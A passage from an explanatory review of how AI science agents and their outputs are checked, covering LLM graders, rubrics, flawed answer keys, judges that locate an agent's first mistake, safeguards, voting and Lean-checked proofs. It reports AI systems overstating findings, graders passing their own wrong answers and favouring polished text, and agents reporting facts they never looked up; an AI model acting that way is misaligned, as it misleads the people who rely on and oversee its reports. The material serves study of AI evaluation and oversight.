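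Still, the gap fits the evaluators' more general observation that Kosmos tended to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues also think it confused statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. A statistics program can calculate a significance level correctly without establishing that the result matters.

In one of its best results, Kosmos drew too strong a claim from a correct analysis. It examined chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded that cooling increased the recycling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 main chemicals were almost identical to those in a human analysis it had not seen.

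Kosmos then tried to rule out another explanation, that the brain was making nucleotides from scratch. It looked for a correlation between the nucleotides and their ingredients, found no strong one and rejected the explanation. The calculation was valid, but the data included only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Distinguishing recycling from new production would have required measurements over time.

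Kosmos also produced findings that held up in other datasets. In brain cells from ageing mice, it found falling activity in a group of genes that help maintain the cell membrane. Mitchener and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline in data from another research group.

Finding the errors takes a lot of expert time. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. If those claims were as accurate as the ones in the audit, about five per discovery would be wrong. Kosmos links every claim to its code or a paper, which makes the claims easier to check. But Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

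## Why do language-model graders approve wrong chemistry and biology?

Checking scientific answers by hand is slow, so many researchers use a grader, a language model that scores finished answers. In an early warning about this practice, four expert chemists and a GPT-4 grader assessed the same answers in ChemCrow's 2023 evaluation and disagreed about which system was better.

### The ChemCrow evaluation

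Bran and colleagues worked with expert chemists to set 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. The tasks included finding a way to make the drug safinamide and proposing a molecule similar to paracetamol. ChemCrow answered the prompts using its tools, while GPT-4 was told to act as an expert chemist and answered the same prompts without tools.

The four chemists scored each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and how fully it completed the task, then chose the answer they preferred. They saw the two answers in random order. ChemCrow's format of thoughts and actions would have identified it, so Bran and colleagues added a step that rewrote its output as an ordinary answer. They also turned chemical names and SMILES strings into drawings, which was difficult for some of GPT-4's answers because the name of a substance often didn't match the reaction that was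 supposed to produce it.

The grader was a separate instance of GPT-4, told to act as a teacher assessing students. It graded each answer on whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, and listed strengths and weaknesses. It had no reference answer to compare with.

The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow overall. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, ChemCrow scored 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 scored 4.79. GPT-4 did better on some easy tasks, because ChemCrow's instructions favoured using tools even when GPT-4 had memorised the whole answer. Unlike the chemists, the grader preferred GPT-4 on average, usually because GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete.

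The two assessments could differ widely, as they did for Takemoto's catalyst, which ChemCrow made on the robot. ChemCrow proposed a single reaction between two starting materials, while GPT-4 proposed six steps. The first of the six attaches a protecting group to an alcohol to temporarily stop it from reacting, and the last removes the group. This would leave an alcohol in the product, but Takemoto's catalyst doesn't contain one. The grader gave GPT-4's plan the higher grade and wrote that it "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis".

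The grader's overall preference for GPT-4 is less certain than this example. The preprint's abstract claims only that the grader could not distinguish ChemCrow's answers from clearly wrong ones by GPT-4. There were only 14 tasks, and one, about nitroglycerin, was not scored in the preprint because ChemCrow refused to continue. In the preprint, the chemists rated ChemCrow higher on all three measures, including reasoning. In the journal version, however, Bran and colleagues report similar reasoning scores for the two systems, which they expected because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both.

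### The argument from missing knowledge

Bran and colleagues argue that if a model doesn't understand a question well enough to answer it, it can't assess other answers either. GPT-4 often lacked the chemistry knowledge to plan a synthesis, so as a grader it couldn't recognise a bad plan and relied on how the answer read. They concluded that such graders are unusable for benchmarks where factual accuracy matters.

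However, checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A grader can find the mistake in GPT-4's last step just by comparing the product, which contains an alcohol, with the target, which doesn't. That comparison doesn't require knowledge of how to make the catalyst, so missing knowledge may not fully explain why the grader approved the plan.

Part of the disagreement may also come from different criteria, because the chemists scored factual correctness separately, while the grader's instructions covered only the task and the thought process. The grader may have given longer or smoother answers higher scores even when it could recognise the chemical errors. It may also have scored text from its own model higher, but this is a weaker explanation because GPT-4 wrote both sets of answers. Bran and colleagues didn't vary any of these conditions, so their experiment can't separate the causes.

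### Grading with and without the right answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument more directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a full reference answer, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then graded the answers. Because people had already marked those models' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each grader could answer correctly.

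They measured agreement between graders and experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose an expert and a grader each mark 80% of answers as correct. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 84% of the time, κ is only (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

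The table shows κ when graders marked one answer at a time.

| Grader | Could answer the question, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
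| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

When graders couldn't answer a question themselves and had no reference answer, they agreed with the experts little more than chance would predict. A correct reference raised agreement sharply on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain the low agreement. Letting GPT-4o write its own reference for these questions didn't help, and agreement (κ) was 0.13.

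These results support the argument of Bran and colleagues for a grader that works without a reference. They also show that the problem can be fixed by putting the missing knowledge in the grader's prompt. A small model with an expert's reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as human references, with an average κ of 0.61 compared with 0.69.

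But a model could grade poorly even when it knew the answer. GPT-4o's κ was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. Graders also passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. The questions covered finance, mathematics and reasoning, and all the graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models grading chemistry.

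A more recent study of mathematics grading, *RealMath-Eval* (2026), points to leniency as a separate cause. Its graders tended to give too many marks to solutions with a plausible approach or a correct final result. In two of the cases it analyses, the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score, so more knowledge would not have helped.

### What a rubric changes

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points for each, written by someone who knows what a good answer contains. The grader checks the answer against each criterion instead of forming a general impression. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025) uses rubrics to grade answers to problems from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. Each answer starts with full points, and the grader deducts a set number for each specified error or omission.

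A rubric for Takemoto's catalyst might give four points for starting materials that supply both nitrogen atoms attached to the ring, three for joining the two halves correctly, two for preserving the molecule's handedness and one for workable conditions. GPT-4's plan started from a ring with one nitrogen and one oxygen attached, so it would have lost the first four points however well it was written.

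*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a leading model reads an exam once and turns the official solutions into rubrics, which other models use to grade answers. With a rubric, small, cheap graders gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. The graders also showed no preference for long answers or for models from their own family. Without the rubric, scores rose, graders disagreed more and extra reasoning made a difference. The official answer provided nearly all of the rubric's benefit, which fits the results of Krumdick and colleagues.

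Simple criteria seem to work best. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, compared yes-or-no grading of each criterion with three-way grading that allowed partial credit. Agreement between graders and people was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no grading. However, yes-or-no grading loses some detail. If a chemistry question gives points only when every part is right, an answer with three correct parts scores the same as an answer with one. *ChemLabs on ChemO* therefore uses a language model to estimate partial credit on such questions, which brings back some of the judgement the rubric was meant to remove.

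A grader with a rubric still has to understand the answer. In the Takemoto example, it has to work out from a chemical name how many nitrogen atoms the ring carries. *ScienceArena* (2026), which grades answers to recent science olympiads, found close agreement between its graders and medallists overall, but structure-heavy chemistry was the hardest case. A written description may fit more than one molecule, so the grader can't always identify the intended one. *ScienceArena* recommends having an expert check these answers when resources allow.

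A rubric can also be too narrow. A valid route that adds the second nitrogen later would lose the first four points. This matters more in research than in exams, because a research question may have several good answers that nobody anticipated.

### How closely graders match experts

In materials science, *MSQA* (2025) found that GPT-4o's grades matched those of human annotators in 77% of cases. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini had much the same weaknesses as ChemCrow's grader. It often passed long answers that were wrong, accepted vague or irrelevant explanations and missed scientific errors. It marked 96% of one model's long answers as correct, and *MSQA* cites that model's results as a clear example of the grader's bias towards length.

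A raw agreement rate such as 77% can make a grader look more reliable than it is. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 graders over about 541,000 judgements, found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The rate also has to be compared with how often experts agree with one another, since no grader can agree with both experts when they disagree.

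In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two researchers with chemistry expertise and a language-model grader scored predictive reasoning, among other qualities, in 60 records of models planning experiments. The paper measures their agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two graders put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The table also includes results from *ResearchRubrics* and from *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional work outside the laboratory and uses rubrics written by experts. Macro F1, another measure of agreement from 0 to 1, gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and those it doesn't.

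| Study and material | Measure | Grader and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Accuracy*, individual records | Spearman's ρ | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.65 |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, average for each model | Spearman's ρ | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.94 |
| *PRBench*, professional tasks | Cohen's κ | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *ResearchRubrics*, research reports | Macro F1 | 0.72 to 0.76 | at best, at least 0.12 higher |

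In the chemistry study, the grader agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was much higher for model averages than for individual records because averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions. A grader can therefore be reliable enough to rank several models but not to decide whether a single experiment is well designed. The experts' agreement with each other on individual records was only 0.65, so a second expert wouldn't settle every case either.

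*ResearchRubrics* reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, which is slightly below the results on *ResearchRubrics* itself. This figure should be compared with agreement among doctors, because they often disagree about complex cases.

Some graders do far worse on open-ended research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared pairs of research plans in each of 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of experts 50% of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of three language models agreed 69% of the time (κ = 0.30). Agreement was higher on concrete questions, such as whether a plan met the stated requirements, than on how clearly it set out the work.

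The graders in that study were also stricter than the experts on individual rubric items, marking answers down on criteria that the experts considered satisfied. This is probably because the graders gave less credit for partly meeting a criterion. So graders don't always err towards approval. ChemCrow's grader, which overrated polished answers, had no criteria to apply.

Newer models agree very closely with chemists on some tasks, such as judging how well a chemistry question is written. In *ChemExplain* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 600 chemistry questions that experts had also rated, on criteria such as whether the wrong options were plausible and whether the answer was unambiguous. The models' average agreement with the experts was between 0.92 and 0.95 on Gwet's AC₂, another measure that corrects for chance. This doesn't show that the models can grade answers,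 because a model can recognise a well-written question without being able to tell whether a new answer to it is right.

Using several graders gives only limited protection against wrong approvals. *ScienceArena*'s graders gave an item exactly the same score in all three repeats 90% to 97% of the time, and graders from different companies usually produced similar scores. This consistency rules out a lot of random error, but a grader can repeat the same mistake every time. Graders can also share mistakes, and a majority vote won't correct a misconception about a reaction that they all hold. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an earlier study of more than 350 models found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

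### When the answer key is wrong

A reference answer improves grading only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by giving expert references wrong conclusions while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' average κ was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. An unrelated reference from another question did not cause such a drop. A slightly wrong reference is more harmful because it looks relevant, and it leads graders to reject correct answers.

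Published benchmarks also contain errors of this kind. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 older mathematics and reasoning questions and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the references, all written by GPT-4.

The best-known dispute over wrong answers in science concerns *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, January 2025). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed mistakes in the answer key while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. It then audited the text-only questions in these subjects and estimated that published, peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

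FutureHouse attributed the errors to the way the benchmark rewarded questions that were hard for AI. Questions were accepted only if leading models failed to give the expected answer, which favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps only 95 of the sound questions. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the benchmark is then faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions.

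Expert review didn't remove enough of these questions. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which made the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, had already offered rewards to people who found major errors.

FutureHouse's audit combined human review with AI analysis, so some of its verdicts may depend on the kind of system whose mistakes are at issue. An answer that conflicts with one published paper isn't necessarily wrong, since the paper may be mistaken or may describe different conditions. The 29% figure applies only to the benchmark's text-only biology and chemistry questions.

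The benchmark's makers responded by having experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported in a revised version of their paper that the experts disagreed with the answer in about 18% of cases. The rate rose to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's estimate, when the review conditions were more like those of FutureHouse's audit. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, which is more useful for measuring progress in these subjects.

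Even by the lower estimate, 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, so a scientist who answered every question correctly would score about 82%. A model could score higher only by reproducing some of the key's errors. Small differences between models near that level would therefore be weak evidence of which one knows more science.

A grader with good scientific knowledge might overrule a wrong answer key, but it may then fail to follow a reference it has been told to use. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 graders to mark by the reference they were given. On science questions where the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a grader would score by rejecting every answer. Accuracy hardly fell when the wrong reference matched the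 grader's prior belief, so the graders could follow the procedure but gave priority to their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation that persists in more capable models, although newer models did better in their own tests. On the same science questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and Qwen-3-30B did much better with written reasoning than without it. But a grader that follows its reference answer this closely will also follow it when the reference is wrong by accident. Giving several graders the same reference would make the error harder to notice, because they may agree with one another only because they all copied it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), agreement among 11 graders rose from 77% to 81% when they received references written by GPT-4o.

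### Where people and laboratories are still needed

Models have much more chemical knowledge now than when GPT-4 graded ChemCrow. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* describes ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions on which the best models, on average, outscored the best human chemists in the study. The same models failed some basic tasks and were overconfident in their answers. A grader this capable will often have the knowledge needed for a routine question, but its confidence doesn't reliably indicate when it lacks that knowledge.

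Even a more knowledgeable grader can still approve wrong answers from the newest systems, because their answers tend to be harder to assess. One remedy is to have experts label a sample of answers and use those labels to correct the grader's scores statistically. However, if the grader is no more accurate than the model it assesses, it has been proven that no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A laboratory that would need 1,000 expert labels to measure a leading model's accuracy without a grader would still need at least 500 with one.

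Bran and colleagues' conclusion is now too pessimistic for exam questions with a verified answer. A current model with a good rubric can do most of the marking, leaving experts to check the answer key and any answers that depend on complicated structures. Research plans and interpretations need more expert attention, because experts disagree about them and model graders have matched experts' preferences less reliably.

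Neither graders nor experts can check some answers until somebody does an experiment. For example, a chemist could have judged whether the target wavelength of ChemCrow's new chromophore was plausible, but nobody could have put the correct value in a rubric before chemists had made the molecule and measured it.

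## What catches an error before it reaches the end?

Developers use a judge, a language model that reads the trajectory, to look for the agent's first mistake. A grader can't locate that mistake because it scores only the finished answer. With a reliable judge, the harness could stop a run soon after an error, and developers could see which step to fix.

### Judges that read the whole run

Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges on TRAVERSE, a benchmark they made from 1,423 of their annotated runs. Each judge read a complete run, decided whether it contained a mistake and, if so, named the first one. The first two columns of figures show how often each judge named the exact step that people had marked. The last two show how well it distinguished software runs that contained a mistake from those that didn't.

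| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Share of faulty software runs it flagged | Share of its flagged software runs that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
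| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The best judge found the first mistake in only 26.8% of faulty software runs and 32.3% of faulty terminal runs. Judges often came close, though. GPT-5.5 named a step within three of the right one in 48.7% of faulty software runs. That is close enough to help a person debug the run, but a harness that undid everything from the named step onwards could keep the mistake or throw away good work. Most of these models now have successors, which may do better.

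GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of the faulty biology runs, but there were only 38 of these runs and they were short. The people who labelled them could also see suggestions from language models. They were told to check every step themselves, but the labels may still be biased towards those suggestions.

Flagging every run without reading it would have scored almost as well as the best judges did at telling whether a run went wrong. The best F1 scores, which combine the last two columns of the table into one number, were 70% for software and 88% for terminal tasks. Flagging every run would have scored 68% and 86%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs contained a mistake. Five of the six judges scored below that 68% on software. Rahman and colleagues use these F1 scores as evidence that telling whether a run went wrong is much easier than telling where.

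The judges also made opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs but also about 55% of the sound ones, an estimate based on its other scores. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound runs but missed 68% of the faulty ones.

Simpler checks can miss even more. A text search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions in these researchers' runs.

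### Training a small judge

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own judge, Scout, in two stages. Scout has 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen 3.5-397B. The human labels marked each step as correct or wrong without explaining why, so the researchers gave the labels to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write the explanations. They kept only explanations whose verdicts matched every label, and trained Scout to imitate them on 1,904 runs.

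The second stage was reinforcement learning. Scout wrote four analyses of each run, a program scored them against the human labels, and training made the better-than-average analyses more likely.

Early in training, when most of Scout's attempts to find mistakes are clumsy, the wrong reward would teach it to stop looking. One such reward is the average of R_c, the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i, the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Suppose a run has 20 steps, two of them wrong. An analysis that labels all 20 steps correct has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so it scores 0.5. An analysis that catches one of the two mistakes but also flags 10 of the 18 correct steps has R_c = 0.44 and R_i = 0.5, so it scores only 0.47.

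Scout's reward therefore uses the product, R_c × R_i. Calling every step correct now scores 0, as does calling every step wrong, while the clumsy analysis scores 0.22. But if none of the four analyses catches a mistake, all four products are 0, none is better than average, and Scout learns nothing from that run. The researchers fixed this by adding a smaller reward for the right verdict on the run as a whole:

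r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V.

V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_step is R_c × R_i for a run that contains a mistake. For a run without a mistake, R_step is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, even in the biology runs, though it had not been trained on biology. They also used Scout to choose between several attempts at the same task. It estimated the probability that each attempt was correct, and the harness kept the one with the highest estimate.

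On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench, with about three attempts at each of 500 software repairs, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. Another agent in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, already reached 76.8% with a single attempt. The researchers note that most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which may explain the larger gain there.

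Choosing between attempts doesn't repair any of them, so it can't help if they all failed. The agent must also be able to repeat the task safely. It can make each attempt in a separate copy of a code repository and keep the best one, but it can't take back emails it has already sent.

### What each safeguard could have reached

Wang and colleagues asked which safeguards besides a judge might have stopped the 95 failures they analysed. For each run, the annotator, Claude, listed every safeguard that could have accessed a sign of the error and acted on the affected part of the system, then picked the most direct one. The table leaves out three safeguards listed for fewer than 20% of the runs.

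| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for detecting a stalled run and ending it | 40% | 14 |
| Source attached to every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
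| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Rules on permitted actions during the run | 32% | 3 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

Using independent judges was a possible remedy in the most runs, but it was rarely the most direct one. In 20 runs, the most direct remedy was requiring a source for every stored fact. In most of those runs, an agent had reported something it never looked up. A program can enforce this rule every time, whereas a judge has to notice that the fact is suspicious.

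When a manager gave its team a garbled version of the user's question, a task contract would have helped, because the harness could have compared the team's brief with the original question. An agent can sometimes re-check a belief with a single command. The terminal agent that wrongly believed it had no permission to create a shared folder could have listed the parent directory and found the folder already there. Fan and colleagues propose re-checking on a schedule, by comparing a chain with a reliable source every nine steps.

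All these figures come from judging recorded runs. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The TRAVERSE results also show that having access to the evidence is much easier than using it correctly.

Many agent systems can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state that the harness can restore later. In 35 of the 95 runs, restoring the agent to the moment before the error would have been enough to fix it. In 56 others, the problem was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state shared by several agents.

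Yet by this count, checkpoints could have helped in only one run. The two figures are compatible because a saved copy doesn't show that anything is wrong. Something else has to detect the error and identify a point before it.

Even the figure of 35 is probably too favourable for agents that act on outside systems, because in almost all of these runs the agents changed nothing that other people or services used. Restoring the notes of the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" would not have changed the name back. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing that restored agents can repeat completed actions, including payments.

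Some experimental evidence supports making agents check what they have received before they act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose agents had to share something, such as the money for a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed orders than running them again. The best remedy depended on the setting, however. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped.

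### Voting on very small steps

Another approach is to make each step so reliable that few errors are left to catch. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps, had a language model answer each step several times, and chose an answer by vote before moving on.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

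Each call to the model contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. It never received the rest of the history, so it couldn't imitate earlier mistakes. The harness kept requesting answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

To see how much this helps, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case, because in practice the wrong votes may be split. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the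 vote picks the right answer with probability

P(vote) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and all s steps are right with probability P(vote)^s.

If p is 99%, the odds that a single answer is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of four votes raises the odds to 99⁴ to 1, or about 96 million to 1, so a run of a million moves will probably contain no errors. The table shows the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error.

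| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

With 99% accuracy and a required lead of four votes, the harness needs only about 4.1 answers per move on average. Each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs just one more vote in the lead to keep the overall chance of error about the same.

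Voting works only if the steps are small. If the harness voted on blocks of 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get a whole block right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the votes would almost never include two matching correct answers. By the paper's formula, the task would cost about 23,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

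### When voting fails

The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that p is the same at every step. In practice, a model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer at a particular step. If the right answer has a probability of only 40% at some step, requiring a lead of three votes selects it 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. More voting then makes a wrong result more likely, and a wrong result at one step is enough to ruin the whole task.

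Errors in the Hanoi experiment were not fully independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The harness reduced correlated errors by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to more steps where the first two votes were both wrong. A formatting error can therefore be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, and constrained decoding, which forces every answer into the right format, would hide it.

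Voting also requires answers that software can compare and check. In the puzzle, the harness could test whether two answers were identical, and the researchers could measure the model's accuracy beforehand because they knew the correct move for every position. Most tool calls are harder to compare and check. Two web searches can use different words and be equally good, so a language model might have to decide whether they count as the same vote, and it could decide wrongly.

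A vote can't correct a wrong input either. If a name lookup returns the molecule that smells of caraway when the user wanted the one that smells of spearmint, every voter receives the same wrong string, and they may all agree on the next step.

The prompt also gave the model a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the experiment shows that a model can follow a known procedure for a very large number of steps. It doesn't test whether a model can find a procedure on its own, and many planning mistakes in real runs arise when the model has to find one.

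### When several agents share the work

Voting uses many calls to the same model, but developers also build teams in which each agent does part of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each system the same tools and about the same amount of computation.

In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, agents discuss the task with one another. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

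The best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures created. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The effect on success depended heavily on the task. The table shows average success rates on four of the benchmarks. The approximate figures come from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

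| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web browsing | 32% | about 21% | about 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | about 56% | about 62% | 66% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

In financial analysis, where agents could examine different sources at the same time, replacing a single agent with a centralised team reduced the failure rate from 65% to 37%. In Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, the same change raised the failure rate from 43% to 72%. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. The messages between agents used computation that the single agent spent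 on the task.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams with central checking contain errors better. Centralised teams beat independent ones on all four tasks in the table, but decentralised teams, which have no central checker, beat centralised ones on three of the four. On terminal tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse than a single agent and independent teams did 2% better, although each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of those tasks. The results are stronger evidence against combining unchecked outputs than they are for any particular team structure.

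How precisely agents exchange work may matter as much as who checks it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble treating one another as long-lived peers with separate goals.

### Proofs with every step checked

The strongest evidence that errors don't have to compound comes from formal mathematics, where the inputs and outputs are exact. In 2026, teams of agents wrote proofs with tens of thousands of dependent parts in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called the kernel checks that each theorem's proof follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

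In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Claude wrote it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the agents had a 99.9% chance of getting each theorem right and nothing checked their work, the chance of getting all 29,500 right would be less than one in six trillion.

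Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent that planned a proof around a false claim about the denominators of certain functions. Another agent pointed out the error, and the first dropped its plan. If neither had noticed, Lean's kernel would still have rejected a proof that relied on the false claim.

Because of this check, mistakes delay the work but don't spread. Suppose an agent's attempt to prove a theorem succeeds only 10% of the time. Without a checker, the agent would get two theorems in a row right only 1% of the time. With a perfect checker, agents can retry each proof until it passes, so 29,500 theorems take about 295,000 attempts on average. The work grows in proportion to the length of the chain, and the finished chain contains no errors.

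In November, a larger team of agents reproduced the proof with less guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with Lean and could test a proof before submitting it to the shared version, where a grader checked it again. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and required a third as much generated text.

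This team had a head start, so the two times aren't directly comparable. It received 60 statements that outlined a route to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the argument, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. But no researcher directed it during the run.

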